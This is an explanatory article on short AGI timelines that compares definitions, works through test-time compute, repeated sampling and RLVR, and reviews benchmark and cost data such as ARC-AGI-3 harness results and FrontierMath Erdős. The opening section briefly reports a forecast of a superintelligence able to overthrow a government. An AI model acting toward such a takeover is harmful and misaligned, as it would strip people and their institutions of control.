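# Could AGI arrive within a year? The short-timeline scenarios and what they depend on

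## What it means to say that AGI is a year away

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Counting from December 2026, "within a year" means by the end of 2027. The idea that AGI could arrive that soon gained force in late 2024, when models began to improve by working longer on each question, and returned in November 2026 for different reasons. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly thanks to AI itself. Five days later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecast for the full automation of AI research into 2027. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), the AI safety researcher of that name gave a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence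 able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (Anews, 2026) reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". These views are not a consensus. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) found that even the people who worry most about AI mostly place the extreme risks a few years off. Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence in METR's report, because Anthropic redacted it.

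### What forecasters mean by AGI

The blogger thezvi complained in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that "different people are talking about different things" in the November forecasts, and the definitions support his complaint.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that work includes plumbing and nursing, so a system might need robot bodies to qualify. OpenAI has not stuck to this wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't require robots and sets no threshold. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (Heise, 2026) reports that the company's newest principles focus less on a future AGI than the charter did.

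Anthropic writes of "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker does and to work on its own for weeks. His description also requires millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, worked out that such a system would have to automate virtually all of AI research and development, virtually all the remote scientific work at any given company in most of the relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

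Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a much lower bar with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He gave nearly the same definition in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, so his date for AGI depends on which definition is used.

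A forecaster could also use a much stricter definition than Legg's, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under that definition, AI that fell short in just one of these occupations would not yet count as AGI.

The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), largely gave up the word AGI and put narrower milestones in its place, two of which recur in the arguments about 2027:

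- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** can do all of an AI company's research without people. Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the same group, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would sooner fire its human researchers and keep the AI than have the best human team in the world with no AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. In the group's exact test, the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not all of them at once.

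The group loosened its definition of a SAR in December 2025. Before then, a SAR had to be as capable as the company's best researchers would be if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Now it only has to match the best researchers, so older and newer SAR dates are hard to compare.

The TED-AI test concerns what a system could do, and employers may take years to act on that. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten missed this distinction when he responded to a forecast that gave a 25% chance of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. He argued that if this happened, employment in those fields should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and he offered to bet on it. But a system could meet the definition in November 2027 while nearly everyone in those fields still had a job in December.

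### One system, six verdicts

Suppose that in late 2027 an AI company has a system that runs its research better than its best people could, writing the code, choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. The system also outperforms the people who now do 60% of American remote jobs. It keeps failing at the other 40%, such as steering a custody case to a settlement or managing a hospital's purchasing, because that work depends on months of half-remembered context.

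| Definition | What the system must do | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Replace the best human AI research team | Passes |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Passes if only desk work counts, fails if physical work does |
| Minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks most people can do | Probably fails, since ordinary office workers manage jobs that it cannot |
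| Powerful AI | Automate AI research and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs | Fails |
| TED-AI | Be able to automate 95% of US remote jobs | Fails, at 60% |
| A 90th-percentile bar | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Fails |

Two forecasters can expect the same events and still give dates for AGI that are four years apart. If both expect this system in 2027 and expect AI to take over the remaining jobs by 2031, the one who uses "AGI" to mean a SAR will say 2027, and the one who means TED-AI will say 2031. Systems could also meet the definitions in different orders. The imagined system reaches SAR while probably missing minimal AGI. A system with the all-round abilities of an ordinary office worker would reach minimal AGI but not SAR, since most office workers could not run an AI laboratory.

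When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists, so people could draw opposite conclusions from the same scores. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up, of which an AGI should manage at least eight.

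Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, so a real difference between the two milestones can hardly explain the 69-year gap. Some of it must come from how people react to the phrasing, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single survey median.

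### How a model comes to solve a hard problem

The arguments about 2027 use a handful of technical terms, and one mathematics problem is enough to explain most of them. What are the last three digits of 7^9999, that is, of 9,999 sevens multiplied together? The full number runs to more than 8,000 digits, so the question is hard for anyone who has to answer on the spot. It gives way to a trick. 7^20 ends in 001, so 7^10000, which is 7^20 multiplied by itself 500 times over, ends in 001 as well. The number sought must therefore give something ending in 001 when multiplied by 7 once more. Since 7 × 143 = 1001, the answer is 143. (Current models solve far harder problems than this one, but they learn to do it in the same way.)

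*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training. Developers give the model a piece of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of pieces of data, according to 80,000 Hours in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. By the end of pretraining, the model has processed a good deal of number theory. But when given a question about 7^9999, it may still produce the kind of text that tends to follow such a question on a web page, a three-digit number stated with confidence but quite possibly wrong.

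*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) comes afterwards. Developers give the model many problems whose answers a program can check, and let it write out its working before it answers. If an attempt ends in the correct answer, 143, they adjust the parameters to make that sort of working more likely. Any other answer earns no reward. The model can discover the trick with 7^20 without being taught, by trying small powers and looking for a repeating pattern, and the reward makes it more likely to use that approach again. This training greatly improved performance on hard questions. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through this kind of training, reached 70% in 2024.

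The word "verifiable" is an important restriction, because a program can instantly check an answer such as 143 but not whether a company chose the right strategy. Most of the definitions above include plenty of work that can't be checked so quickly. A SAR needs much less of it, which is one reason so many short forecasts depend on automating AI research.

*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses to work on a task after training. On the 7^9999 problem, the user might let the model write ten pages of working instead of one, which gives it room to notice and correct a mistake. Or the user might run the problem 1,000 times and take the most common answer. Both methods increase the cost of an answer without changing the model's parameters.

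An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so going from one attempt to 1,000 is an increase of three orders of magnitude. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it can greatly affect the model's performance. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

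### Forecasts with an "if" in them

The November forecasts mostly carry a condition. Christiano's 1 in 3 assumes that nobody slows down, and Lifland and colleagues likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, meaning that faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster again. Headlines tend to drop the "if". To get from a conditional forecast to a plain one, a forecaster has to put a number on the condition too:

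P(AGI within a year) = P(condition holds) × P(AGI | condition holds) + P(condition fails) × P(AGI | condition fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". Here is the sum with invented numbers, which are nobody's forecast. Let the condition be that acceleration compounds, and say it has a 20% chance of holding. If it holds, AGI within a year has a 50% chance; if it fails, 2%. Then

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.1 + 0.016 = 0.116

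or a little under 12%. The person behind these numbers can honestly say "even odds, if acceleration compounds" on Monday and "about one in nine" on Tuesday.

Splitting the forecast this way also shows where two people disagree. Someone who accepts the 50% and the 2% but gives the condition a 60% chance of holding arrives at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.308. They disagree only about whether acceleration compounds, and data from inside the companies could help settle that. Someone else might keep the condition at 20% but doubt that even compounding acceleration would produce AGI so soon. Lowering the 50% to 20% gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.056, and better measurements of today's acceleration would do little to change that person's mind.

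The same calculation applies to Christiano's figure. If there were a 60% chance that nobody slows down (again an invented number), and no chance of superintelligence within the year otherwise, his 1 in 3 would become an overall chance of 1 in 5. Redwood Research's late-2025 estimate of about 6% for powerful AI by early 2027 also depended on a condition. Progress that fast would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough big enough to break the existing trends, and such breakthroughs in AI seem to happen closer to once a decade than once every couple of years. The overall probability therefore stays low even if a breakthrough would very likely be enough.

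The case for 2027 rests mainly on two conditions, each of which could lead to AGI within a year. The first is that test-time compute keeps producing gains and developers can train later models on the results of that extra computation, so that ability climbs quickly without a much larger pretraining run. The second is that AI speeds up AI research enough to reach a SAR, which then closes the remaining gaps in months. These routes overlap because a company can spend its test-time compute on AI research, so adding their probabilities counts some futures twice.

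## How extra computation at the time of use improves results, and what it costs

The first route to AGI in 2027 depends on test-time compute continuing to improve results. A company can use more of it on a task by having the model write a longer chain of reasoning, by running the model many times and choosing among the answers, or by letting it work for hours with tools. Companies combine all three methods, but each can fail in a different way.

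### Thinking longer

OpenAI built o1, which it launched in September 2024, around the longer chain. The launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives results on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. The older GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%, each with one attempt per problem. (The comparison flatters thinking time a little, because o1 had also had RLVR training.)

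The first drawback to appear was slower answers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, ran o1 on 400 of its public puzzles. The run took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o, or more than ten minutes per puzzle instead of under five seconds.

### Trying many times

A user can also run the same problem again and again from scratch. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

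1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, a hopeless-looking 1%, this comes to 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500.

But the user now has 500 answers, of which about five are right, and picking one at random brings the success rate back to 1%. If a program can check answers perfectly, the user gets a right answer 99% of the time. A checker that accepts every correct answer but also accepts one incorrect answer in a hundred will pass the five good answers and about five bad ones, so picking one of those at random is right about half the time. If the checker wrongly accepts one in ten, it passes about 50 bad answers along with the five good ones.

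Taking the most common answer from many attempts needs no checker, but it works only where the right answer is the most common one. In OpenAI's own figures for o1, a vote among 64 attempts raised the AIME score from 74% to 83%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the score on its biology questions fell slightly. The difference is probably due partly to the answer format. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so mistakes scatter across many values, whereas GPQA is multiple choice, so mistakes can easily concentrate on one tempting option.

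OpenAI raised its AIME score to 93% by using a scoring model, trained to rank answers, to choose among 1,000 attempts. It also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions on each of six problems. The system wrote many candidate programs per problem and selected 50 to submit, which earned 213 points. Random selection would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The system needed no selection method of its own in that case because the contest's grader tested every program and counted the ones that worked.

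The formula also assumes that every problem has the same p. If a model instead has a 2% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, its average is still 1%, but 100 attempts would solve 43% of the problems rather than the 63% the formula predicts, and no number of attempts would solve more than 50%. Repeated sampling helps with problems that a model sometimes solves, but it can't do much for problems that the model never gets right.

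### Working with tools

In an agent run, the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It might write a program, run it, see the error message and fix the bug, so the extra computation gives the model new information as well as more reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one such run on a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. Astra started with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added one for combat, one to model the patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

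That last program matters because an agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right, but can't repair errors, has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps in a row. Long runs are useful to the extent that the agent notices its errors and can go back to fix them. Memory is also a problem, because the record of a long run eventually exceeds the amount of text that the model can process at once.

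### The curve in the o1 chart

OpenAI's launch post for o1 included a chart that shaped much of the discussion afterwards. It plotted accuracy on AIME against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, so that each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. The dots lay roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

score = a + b log10(compute)

Here a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. If b is 10, then 30 more points need three tenfold increases, or 1,000 times as much compute. A question that cost $1 would cost $1,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that this is easy to miss on the chart because few charts use a logarithmic x-axis and the dots seem to climb at a healthy, steady rate.

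OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, but *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that 100 times more inference took o1 from around 20% to around 80%. That makes b about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase, which is steep. The line can't continue indefinitely, because another tenfold increase would put o1 at 110%. The formula describes the middle of a curve that has to flatten near the top and is probably also flat at the bottom, where the model can't make a start on the problem.

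Better training can raise a or b. If b is 10 and training raises a by 10 points, reaching any given score takes a tenth of the compute it did before. If training instead raises b from 10 to 15, gaining 30 points takes 100 times the compute rather than 1,000 times. Unlike raising a, which helps everyone equally, raising b helps the biggest spenders most. A single score therefore doesn't show how much a model improves with more spending. METR (2026) instead describes each AI agent and each human by a function from money spent to score achieved, which can be inverted to find the cost of reaching a chosen score.

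People began to take the curve seriously in December 2024, when OpenAI showed its next model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, a test of small coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize measured o3 at two settings. It scored 75.7% at the lower setting, which cost roughly $20 a task, and 87.5% at the higher one, which used about 172 times as much compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, put the cost of the higher setting at about $3,000 a task. The gain was 11.8 points for a little over two tenfold increases in compute, so b was only about 5 there. The jump that impressed people was mostly in a, since even the cheaper setting matched the average online worker, who scored about 75%.

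### Trading training for thinking time

If training and test-time compute both raise the score, a company can use more of one and less of the other. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using programs that learn to play Hex. Ten times more training cut the search needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15. At that rate, a program would need 15^3, or about 3,400, times as much search to match one with 1,000 times more training.

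Even at that rate, the trade can be worthwhile. No company can make its training run 1,000 times larger within a year, but a company can perhaps use 3,400 times the usual amount of computation on one important problem. It would then get results early that it would otherwise have to wait years for. Hex is a small game with perfect rules, though, so we shouldn't expect the figure of 15 to carry over to language models.

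The exchange rate also affects how a company should divide its budget between training and inference. The January 2025 post cites an Epoch AI analysis which concluded that the leading companies will probably spend similar amounts on each. For example, suppose the exchange is one for one, so that performance depends on training spending multiplied by inference spending. A company that spends $1 billion on training and $9 billion on inference gets a product of 9. If it spends $3 billion on each, the product is still 9, but the total falls from $10 billion to $6 billion. Whenever one side of the budget is much larger than the other, the company can get the same performance for less money by making the split more even.

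Gwern Branwen, an essayist who replied to the post, warned against pushing the swap too far. He argued that search helps at once but its gains then level off, after which a smarter model has to guide it. If search alone were enough, programmers would have solved chess in the 1960s, since even early computers could examine more positions per second than a grandmaster. He thought OpenAI would benefit more from the extra computation by using its results to train the next model, and the case for fast progress depends heavily on that idea.

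### One model under two harnesses

By September 2026 the relation between spending and results had become messier than the o1 chart suggested. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, as well as on finishing. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort:

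| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

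The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises conversations that grow too long.

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model that could beat a Pokémon game, did so badly on these puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of the record once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh every turn, with a shrinking memory of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, the score on the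 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as many output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

In the formula's terms, the harness raised *a* while the cost fell. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlighted the bottom row of the table, where Astra with no reasoning effort under the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort under the Standard harness by 34 points. Extra reasoning can add little with the adapter because its scores are already near the ceiling.

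With the Standard harness, scores generally fell as cost rose. Maximum effort scored highest and cost the least, at $26,098, while low effort cost $38,166 and scored 17.5%. A plausible explanation is that a player who hasn't understood a game keeps making moves, and every move costs money, so more thought per move can mean less computation overall. Scores didn't rise steadily with effort, however: the "none" setting did better than "low".

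Many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. A rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between one model and the next is still enormous, and it's a fairer measure of what changed in the model. The 99.9% Astra scored with the adapter is closer to what customers can get done with it, since they can use the adapter's features too.

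### Open problems at $300 an attempt

ARC-AGI-3 has known solutions that ordinary people can find. Epoch AI tested what spending could achieve on problems that no one had solved. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open questions posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the online catalogue of such questions, chose the ones he thought both significant and hard. The AI has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a program can check it. This is about as close to perfect checking as research gets, and it suits repeated attempts well.

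Each model got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. Four of the five models that Epoch AI ran, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the setup. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

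| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total bill came to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Counting failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. At the table's highest prices, all 14 successes together cost less than $5,400, so failed attempts accounted for well over 95% of the spending.

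Those failures give some evidence about p. Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and three on a third to a half of attempts. On the remaining problems, Epoch AI reports 172 attempts without a success. If Astra had even a 2% chance on each of those attempts, the chance of at least one success would have been 97%. For most of these problems, then, its chance at these budgets was probably either very small or zero, and running another hundred attempts to find out which would be expensive. Epoch AI warns that these extra attempts weren't systematic, and it hasn't yet measured how the number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt.

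Perfect checking also requires proofs to be written in Lean, which can make them far longer. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem, on unit distances, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that no one had yet added to Lean's library. Some of the failures may therefore have involved good ideas that could not be formalised for $300.

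By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. That is far more than Epoch AI's $220,000 had bought. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget. Epoch AI had already complained in September that companies disclose little about the experiments behind such results.

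### Do the gains stay expensive?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued in a series of posts that this kind of progress brings continuing costs. A company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference on every task. Ord claims that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, so a company must pay for those longer outputs to get the gain. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines METR's graphs of the length of task that agents can complete. The graphs leave out what the work costs, and Ord suspected that this cost was growing exponentially too.

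His second claim is that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference. The o1 launch post had a companion chart for training, and there 100 times more reinforcement learning took the score from about 33% to about 66%. That's roughly half the slope of the inference chart. To match the 60 points that 100 times more inference had bought, a company would need about 10,000 times more training of this kind. (Taking the rounded percentages literally gives something nearer 4,000, which shows how rough these readings are.)

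Epoch AI accepted much of this in its February 2026 reply, including the point that new abilities tend to be expensive per task when they first appear, but it doubted that they stay expensive. Developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, chips improve, and newer models reach the same answer in fewer tokens. In its main example, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

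Epoch AI thought the chart was too weak to support the 10,000 figure, because it had only a handful of dots and no numbers on the axis. Epoch also pointed to much smaller-scale research in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope of reinforcement learning. This part of the reply is persuasive, because OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient in 2024, when it was still a small share of the total cost.

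Redwood Research challenged the claim about agents more directly. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a total bill can rise. The AI may be using more computation for the same work, or it may be doing bigger jobs. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, and an AI does a one-hour job for $3 and a ten-hour job for $30, the bill rises tenfold, but the AI costs 3% of the engineer's pay in both cases. Redwood Research compared successive leading models and found that this ratio hadn't increased. Capping AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in the length of task that models could complete. On that evidence, Ord's worry about agents looks mistaken, at least for METR's tasks, most of which are checkable.

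In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues (2025) collected the costs of running benchmarks on past and current models. They found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. They also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had only been possible with costlier models, which is close to Ord's claim about the frontier. These findings can both be true because the first is about matching last year's performance and the second is about reaching this year's level for the first time.

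In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated a much slower decline: the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a measure of capability built from benchmark scores. At that rate, if the job needs the same number of tokens each time, the $50,000 bill would still be $18,000 after two years. His index also didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the gap arises because the larger estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a set score, while his index covers everything on sale, including models that a buyer looking for the lowest price wouldn't choose.

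A price per token also doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a task takes, and those changes were half of Epoch AI's case. In August, Zhu reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was rising faster than token prices were falling. He withdrew the claim in November because his token counts came from a single measurement that he had applied to earlier months. His data therefore don't establish whether the price per task fell or levelled off. He cites a newer Epoch AI estimate, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, that the cost of completing tasks has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says his data can't test it.

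Whether AGI could arrive by the end of 2027 depends partly on how much one year of falling prices raises a model's score. If prices fall tenfold, the same budget buys ten times as much, which adds b points. With b at 10, a year of price falls adds 7 to 10 points at Epoch AI's range of rates and about 2 points at Zhu's 40%. These rates already include a normal year's progress in training cheaper models. So if a task needs 30 more points than today's models can manage, a company has to gain at least 20 of them through unusually fast progress or by spending 100 times as much on each attempt.

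Nobody can give every user 100 times the usual computation. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to a data insight listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but demand is already taking up the savings from cheaper tokens. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023. Epoch AI also thinks a shortage of computing power is likely soon if current trends continue, and that it would raise the price of the most capable models. But an AI company can give 100 times the usual computation to a few hundred of its own research problems while its customers go on getting the usual amount.

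## The argument that AGI follows quickly if these gains are easy to unlock

For AGI to arrive within a year, today's models must already be capable of far more than they usually show, and companies must be able to unlock that ability quickly. Spending 100 times more on a few hundred problems is not enough, because it improves only the answers to those problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of unlocking models' existing abilities in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he called it "unhobbling". He pointed out that people would do badly at hard mathematics if they had to answer immediately, and that early chatbots had to do just that until developers let them write out their working. This change improved results without making the models larger.

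Aschenbrenner thought that short thinking time was still a big handicap for models. He assumed that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens that a model of early 2024 could use well were equivalent to a few minutes of human work. A million tokens would be equivalent to 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible because he expected much larger training runs as well as unhobbling.

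### Five premises

After OpenAI showed o3 in December 2024, a faster version of the argument became possible, without the larger training runs. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Current models already hold most of the knowledge that AGI needs. If that knowledge is easy to unlock, a model that fails at a task should succeed once someone gives it a better prompt, more attempts or the right tools. Work that ordinary professionals manage, and that models still can't do after all this help, counts against the premise.
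2. Longer thinking and RLVR draw the knowledge out. Here "easy" means that a modest amount of extra training keeps bringing harder problems within reach. The bad sign would be a model that gets more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then, but can't solve any others.
3. The gains spread from mathematics and code to open-ended work. In the easy case, a model trained on checkable problems also gets better at negotiating, planning and writing, with no special training in them. If mathematics scores climb for years while these skills lag behind, the premise is in trouble.
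4. Models stay coherent over long runs. If this is easy, a better harness, say one that keeps good notes, is enough to turn a model that can work for an hour into one that can work for a month. Agents that keep losing the thread, however well they do on short tasks, would be evidence against it.
5. Chips and money suffice for wide use. That would be easy if an answer that costs $1,000 this winter cost a few dollars by next winter. The premise fails if the best results go on needing budgets that only an AI company can afford.

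If all five premises hold, AGI requires neither a new idea nor a much larger model, and could follow within about a year. But the argument can fail even if each premise looks likely. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of 0.8^5, or about 33%.

### How far o3 moved people

Some people at OpenAI sounded as though they believed the whole argument. In his reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Gwern Branwen collected signs of their optimism, including Sam Altman's statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Branwen was trying to explain this optimism, but he thought OpenAI neither had AGI nor was about to get it.

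Forecasters moved much less. Ryan Kidd, who wrote the post in January 2025, concluded that AGI "might be a year closer". On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast date for strong AGI had moved a year earlier, to mid-2031, and on the prediction market Manifold it had moved from 2030 to 2029. Kidd noted that both forecasts had been fluctuating anyway. He suggested that forecasters might have partly expected the gains, since letting a model reason step by step wasn't a new idea.

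Another post from the weeks after o3, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, tries to describe the fastest plausible path to AGI. Its definition of AGI is demanding: AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Even on the fast path, the post says, AGI before the end of 2028 is hard to imagine without a run of luck. The field had produced roughly one major breakthrough in the 22 months between GPT-4 and o3, and the post argues that AGI needs several more, including some form of continual learning and a way to handle messy problems that can't be isolated from their context.

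### Turning an expensive answer into a cheap one

The strongest reason to think the gains might compound is Branwen's idea that the next model can be trained on results the current one needs a lot of computation to produce. He thought most discussions of o1 had missed this.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of attempts, and each attempt costs $1. A solution then takes 100 attempts on average and costs $100. The company collects solutions to 10,000 problems for $1 million, using a program to check the answers and discard the failures. It edits each successful transcript to remove the dead ends, leaving a clean path from question to answer. Then it trains the next model to produce that path directly.

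Say the new model solves half of such problems at the first attempt. A solution now costs $2 instead of $100, and the company gets its $1 million back after about 10,200 problems. The new model may also have a 1% chance on harder problems that were hopeless for the old one, so the company can start again with those. (Ordinary RLVR also rewards successful attempts. The additions here are the editing and the option of training a different model, which can be smaller and cheaper to run.)

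The precedent is AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those directly, so the next search started from a stronger network. Branwen noted that by the end, the network was around professional strength without any search. He thought an AI company might do the same with language models and keep the expensive intermediate models private. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability could then fall from 1,000 times the usual cost to 100 times, then 10 times, and eventually below the usual cost.

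In Go, the rules settle who won, but a checker for language models may let errors through. When only 1% of attempts succeed, even a few of these errors can make up much of the training set. The process also needs an occasional success to start from, because a problem the model never solves produces no transcript to learn from. Branwen also doubted far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks quite unlike those in the training. Until someone saw that, he wrote, o1-style training might turn out to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its normal pace.

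### The trouble with uncheckable work

The main objection, raised in the December 2024 LessWrong thread *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?*, is that reinforcement learning works directly only where someone can check the solutions. Most definitions of AGI include work that can't be checked this way, so the process that improves a model's mathematical ability has nothing to reward there.

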